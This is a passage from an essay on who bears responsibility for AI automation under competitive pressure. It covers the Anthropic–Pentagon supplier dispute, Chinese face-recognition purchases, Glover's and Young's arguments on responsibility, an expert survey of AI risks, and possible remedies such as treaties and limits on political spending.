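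Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Congress has moved more slowly. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). The provision was not yet law by mid-October, when only the full House and a Senate committee had passed versions of the bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The White House Accord doesn't fill this gap, because it commits companies, not the government, to safety measures.

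### Should a company hold that check?

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, argues that a company can decline the government's business but can't become part of military systems and then keep a private veto over lawful operations. Voters can't remove Amodei. Many people who dislike AI surveillance would presumably also dislike a weapons maker deciding which wars its missiles could be used in.

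But the department could have respected that principle by ending the contract, and Anthropic had offered to help it leave. It went much further and tried to cut the company off from every military contractor, even for work unrelated to the military. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, each step in this case makes the next one easier, a condition that Leading the Future's campaign has not met so far.

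The choice was Hegseth's and Trump's, since another Secretary could very likely have changed suppliers quietly and kept the job. After 27 February he would have had to defy a presidential order to do that, but Hegseth had made his threat three days before Trump's post.

Foreign rivalry explains part of what happened. A military that expects to fight China has reason to want the best AI and to worry about a supplier that might refuse in wartime. But rivalry doesn't explain the punishment well. Hegseth had told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and giving up a capable model weakens an army against its rivals, at least until it finds an equally good substitute. McCormick also accepted worse castings to get rid of his union. The comparison isn't exact, because the department had other suppliers and may have sincerely thought Claude was a risk. Wanting permission for every lawful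 use is also different from planning mass surveillance, and Lin's account of the facts includes no such plan.

### Face recognition in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched Chinese local authorities' and police forces' contracts for face-recognition systems with records of local unrest. They found that places which had experienced unrest went on to buy more face-recognition AI. The purchases also seemed to curb protests. Good weather usually makes protests more likely, but it had less effect in places that had already bought more of this technology.

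The official purpose of such systems is public security, which covers burglary as well as protest. But the timing of the purchases suggests that the aim is control, because a government mainly worried about burglars, or about the United States, would have no obvious reason to buy more cameras after a demonstration.

The purchases could weaken protest, one of the few checks that Chinese citizens have on their government. No independent court can strike down the purchases. China's 2021 privacy law restricts companies' use of personal data much more than police use.

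The study also found that firms with these contracts developed more new software afterwards, including for commercial customers. So spending on control can strengthen a country's AI industry, and a government could later cite that strength as the reason for the spending.

### Where rivalry explains adoption

Rivalry best explains why governments automate where a foreign opponent could exploit a refusal to do so. An army whose drones wait for an operator may lose to one whose drones react in milliseconds, and its government has little choice once a war has started. Governments face much the same pressure when defending power grids against automated hacking.

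Competition between states explains less about automation in offices that deal with the public, since no country has been conquered because it used people to process housing benefits. A slow and expensive administration does weaken a state over decades, which gives governments a reason to automate eventually, but any particular minister can still keep human caseworkers or a human appeal.

Rivalry with other countries mostly doesn't explain why a government surveils its own citizens. If its foreign rivals disappeared, the government would scale back a programme for catching foreign spies, but it would keep one for finding out who attended a protest, because the people being watched would still be there.

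A reasonable reply is that unrest makes a state weaker abroad. If surveillance prevents unrest cheaply, states that watch their citizens may outlast those that don't, and the process MacInnes and co-authors describe would then apply to surveillance too. That could well happen. It would explain why such states survive, but not why a particular government bought the cameras, just as competition can reward an employer whose motive was to break a union.

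Even for weapons, rivalry between states better explains why a government acquires them than who commands them. An army can match a rival's drones and still require several officials to approve any use of its own drones at home. That rule would barely weaken the army in a war against another state, so a leader who wants to abolish it needs a reason other than rivalry.

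## Responsibility and remedies under competitive pressure

People who automate under competitive pressure often say that if they don't do it, someone else will. In making this excuse, they concede that the result is bad but deny that refusing would make it any better. Managers, AI developers and defence ministers can all make the same excuse, and it is sometimes true.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

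The philosopher Jonathan Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) considers a scientist who could take a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks the country shouldn't develop them, but knows that another applicant will take the job otherwise. Glover judges acts by their consequences, so he finds it hard to answer the argument that taking the job makes no difference. He also finds the argument alarming, because it applies equally to hired killers and torturers, whose work somebody will always be willing to do.

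Glover responds by comparing all the consequences of each choice. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research. Refusing on principle may also make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover thinks these side effects usually give good reasons to refuse, but an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have a sound excuse for doing the work.

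Under competitive pressure, the excuse that someone else would do it anyway works only if the replacement is certain and would do just as much harm just as soon. Suppose a company tells a manager to replace 100 claims staff with AI. If she refuses, there is a 90% chance that the company dismisses her and her successor makes the cuts six months later, and a 10% chance that it drops the plan for five years. On average, her refusal preserves 95 worker-years of employment, 45 from the delay and 50 from the chance that the plan is dropped. Refusing therefore makes a large difference even though someone else will probably make the cuts. Whether she must risk her own job to do so is a separate question.

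The successor might also be harsher. If the manager could find other posts for 30 of the staff and her successor wouldn't, she has a reason to stay and make the cuts herself. But that reason justifies making the cuts only if she actually finds the posts.

She might say instead that one department is too small to affect how much society depends on human workers. Glover answers this kind of argument with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village. Each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they return with moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from each bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each person's act counts as a fraction of the total harm, even if nobody could notice that fraction by itself.

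The bean example doesn't settle the matter if an automated rival would take over the manager's customers, just as another bandit would take her share of the beans. She would have to show how likely the rival is to do this, and how soon.

Several companies are building similar models, so if a frontier developer stopped, another would almost certainly replace it, though not immediately. If the leading American developers are a few months apart, the leader's stopping could delay the most capable models by up to a few months, or longer if its rivals have been hurrying to keep up with it. Developers who consider themselves careful also claim that their rivals would do more harm than they would, rather than the same amount. That is a reason to build AI, not just an excuse, but it requires evidence that they really are more careful.

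A leading developer's refusal could also influence others. Glover describes "spirals", in which the number of people doing something affects how many others do it. For example, a small party that loses votes looks hopeless and then loses more. He says a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter enormously, while most people's would attract little attention. A company whose training delay makes headlines is in a position closer to Russell's.

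Some people would refuse even if the excuse were entirely true, because they don't want to be the one who does the harm. Glover admires the character of such people but doubts the principle, since their refusal may leave others worse off. A safety researcher who resigns from an AI company faces this problem if their replacement will care less about safety.

### Responsibility without guilt

Even if nobody is to blame, somebody has to change the situation. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Iris Marion Young (2006) tried to explain who that should be, using the example of the clothing industry.

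The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which passed its specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, who organised a chain of smaller factories that also sent work to people sewing at home. A factory owner at the bottom of such a chain can say that competitors would undercut anyone who paid more or installed better ventilation. Young accepts that this is often plausible, since many of these factories are close to insolvency. Their governments can similarly say that investors would move to another poor country.

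Young calls the result structural injustice. Many people pursue their own goals within accepted rules, and together they expose large groups to domination or deprivation while giving others power or wealth. The participants help cause this without directing or intending it.

People usually assign responsibility by looking for someone who caused the harm voluntarily and knowingly, an approach Young calls the liability model. She keeps this model for owners who break labour law and for thugs who beat workers. She adds a "social connection model", under which everyone who contributes to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it. They can do this only by acting together, because one shopper's boycott won't change factory conditions. The workers share this responsibility too, since they have the strongest interest in change and know the most about those conditions.

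On this view, an owner who automates only as much as competition requires does nothing wrong, but should help change the rules, for example by supporting a tax on automated tasks. An owner who blames competition for automating but pays a trade association to fight the tax has failed in that responsibility.

One objection is that this lets powerful people off lightly. Maeve McKeown (2024), in *What Is Structural Injustice?*, argues that Young's account lacks an analysis of power. Powerful actors have more "elbow room", meaning more resources to act differently, and they often profit from the status quo. McKeown calls structural injustice "pure" only when nobody intends the outcome and everyone would find it very hard not to take part. In *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024), she calls an injustice "avoidable" if the powerful could reduce it but don't, and "deliberate" if they perpetuate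 it for their own benefit. She classes sweatshops as deliberate, although Young used them to illustrate harm that participants don't intend.

Young argues that people can share responsibility without sharing it equally, and that those with more power to influence the process have more responsibility for changing it. A clothing brand therefore has far more responsibility than a shopper. According to *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* (Gunnemyr 2020), Young holds in her later book that people are responsible because they take part in the process, but that how much each should do depends on their power, privilege, interest and ability to act collectively.

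This answers the complaint that Young treats the brand and the shopper alike, but the brand still faces no penalty if it does nothing. Young worries that blame makes people defensive and leads them to accuse someone else. That is a good reason not to begin with blame when a company might cooperate, but a weaker one once the company has spent money to defeat a rule that would have bound its rivals too. The liability model fits that case well because the spending is a specific act the company could have avoided.

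### Whom experts hold responsible

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, except when naming their top concerns.

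For nearly every risk, the experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Both groups typically received a median rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. The wider public mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered it among the groups most vulnerable to harm. One expert wrote that AI firms are "far more responsible" to the extent that they undermine regulation.

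These ratings fit Young's view that responsibility grows with power. But Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability to act and causal influence, so a high rating could mean that an expert blames developers, or only that the expert thinks developers can help.

The experts also estimated how much harm each risk would cause by 2030, first if organisations and governments added no new protections and then if they took practical, cost-effective measures. The table shows the average probability they gave to catastrophic harm, which includes more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy.

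| Risk | No new protections | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, and "governance failure" means that rules and oversight don't keep up with AI. Saeri and colleagues put these risks at 14% to 17% without new protections. They warn that the two could reinforce each other, because competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage and gives developers a reason to press governments for weaker rules. Developers and governments, the two groups that the experts hold most responsible, could then both fail.

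The experts expected practical measures to cut the risk from competition by more than half, but the risk from power centralization by only about two fifths. Perhaps they think it is easier to ease competitive pressure than to take power away from those who have it. The evidence for this is thin, because the two risks were rated by groups that only partly overlapped, and each person could imagine different measures. Participants weren't asked which remedies would work. They were also specialists in AI risk, and specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

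### Matching remedies to causes

Removing or restraining a leader helps only if another person in the post would act differently. Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor may be such a case, since the choice seems to have been his own. But if fear of China would push any Secretary to do the same, his opponents would use up a rare political opportunity to remove him, and his successor would repeat the threat. Young notes that campaigners against sweatshops seldom try to close a factory, because two more are likely to open elsewhere.

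Congress could instead narrow the law that lets a Secretary label a supplier a risk. That would restrain both Hegseth and his successors, so it is the safer choice when nobody knows how much depends on who is Secretary. But a future Secretary might then act too slowly against a supplier that really is dangerous.

Where almost anyone would act the same way, a common rule works better. Young gives the usual argument that labour standards let decent employers treat workers well without being undersold by less scrupulous ones. Taxes can do the same for firms, and treaties for states. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the weapons that Glover's scientist would have developed and allows international inspections. Governments that had kept such weapons mainly because their rivals did could now give them up together. The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile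 in 2023.

A treaty does much less to stop a government that wants a weapon for reasons other than rivalry. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and international investigators found that its government used sarin, a nerve agent, against the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. A treaty on AI surveillance would have the same weakness, since a government that watches protesters isn't doing it to keep up with its neighbours. Negotiators who mistook its motive for rivalry could spend years on an agreement that the government would sign and then ignore.

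Rules that apply to all companies carry other risks. A mandatory waiting period before developers use new models for research would help those that want to slow down but fear falling behind their rivals. But if the leading developer mainly wants to stay ahead, the rule could protect its lead.

Legislators can't pass a common rule if the people it would restrain can block it. Limits on political spending are meant to reduce that power. In 2024 Maine voters approved a $5,000 limit on individual donations to super PACs, but a federal judge blocked it the following year on free-speech grounds. A similar national limit would have capped the gifts of Leading the Future's four main donors at a few thousand dollars each per committee.

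If donors didn't stop the rules from passing, limiting their donations would restrict political speech for little benefit. Congress might still fail to agree, as it did over the June draft on state AI laws. The limit would also apply to donors who want stricter rules, including Amodei, and money could move to non-profits that don't have to name their donors.

Governments could also limit ownership, for example by breaking up a dominant AI company so that no single owner has so much money and leverage to oppose new rules. A breakup could do serious damage if competition is the real problem, because more competitors mean more automation in the layoff trap and more danger in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of the AI race. A government would therefore do better to set common safety rules before breaking up a developer. But if the developer's owners are blocking those rules, it may have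 to limit their political spending first.
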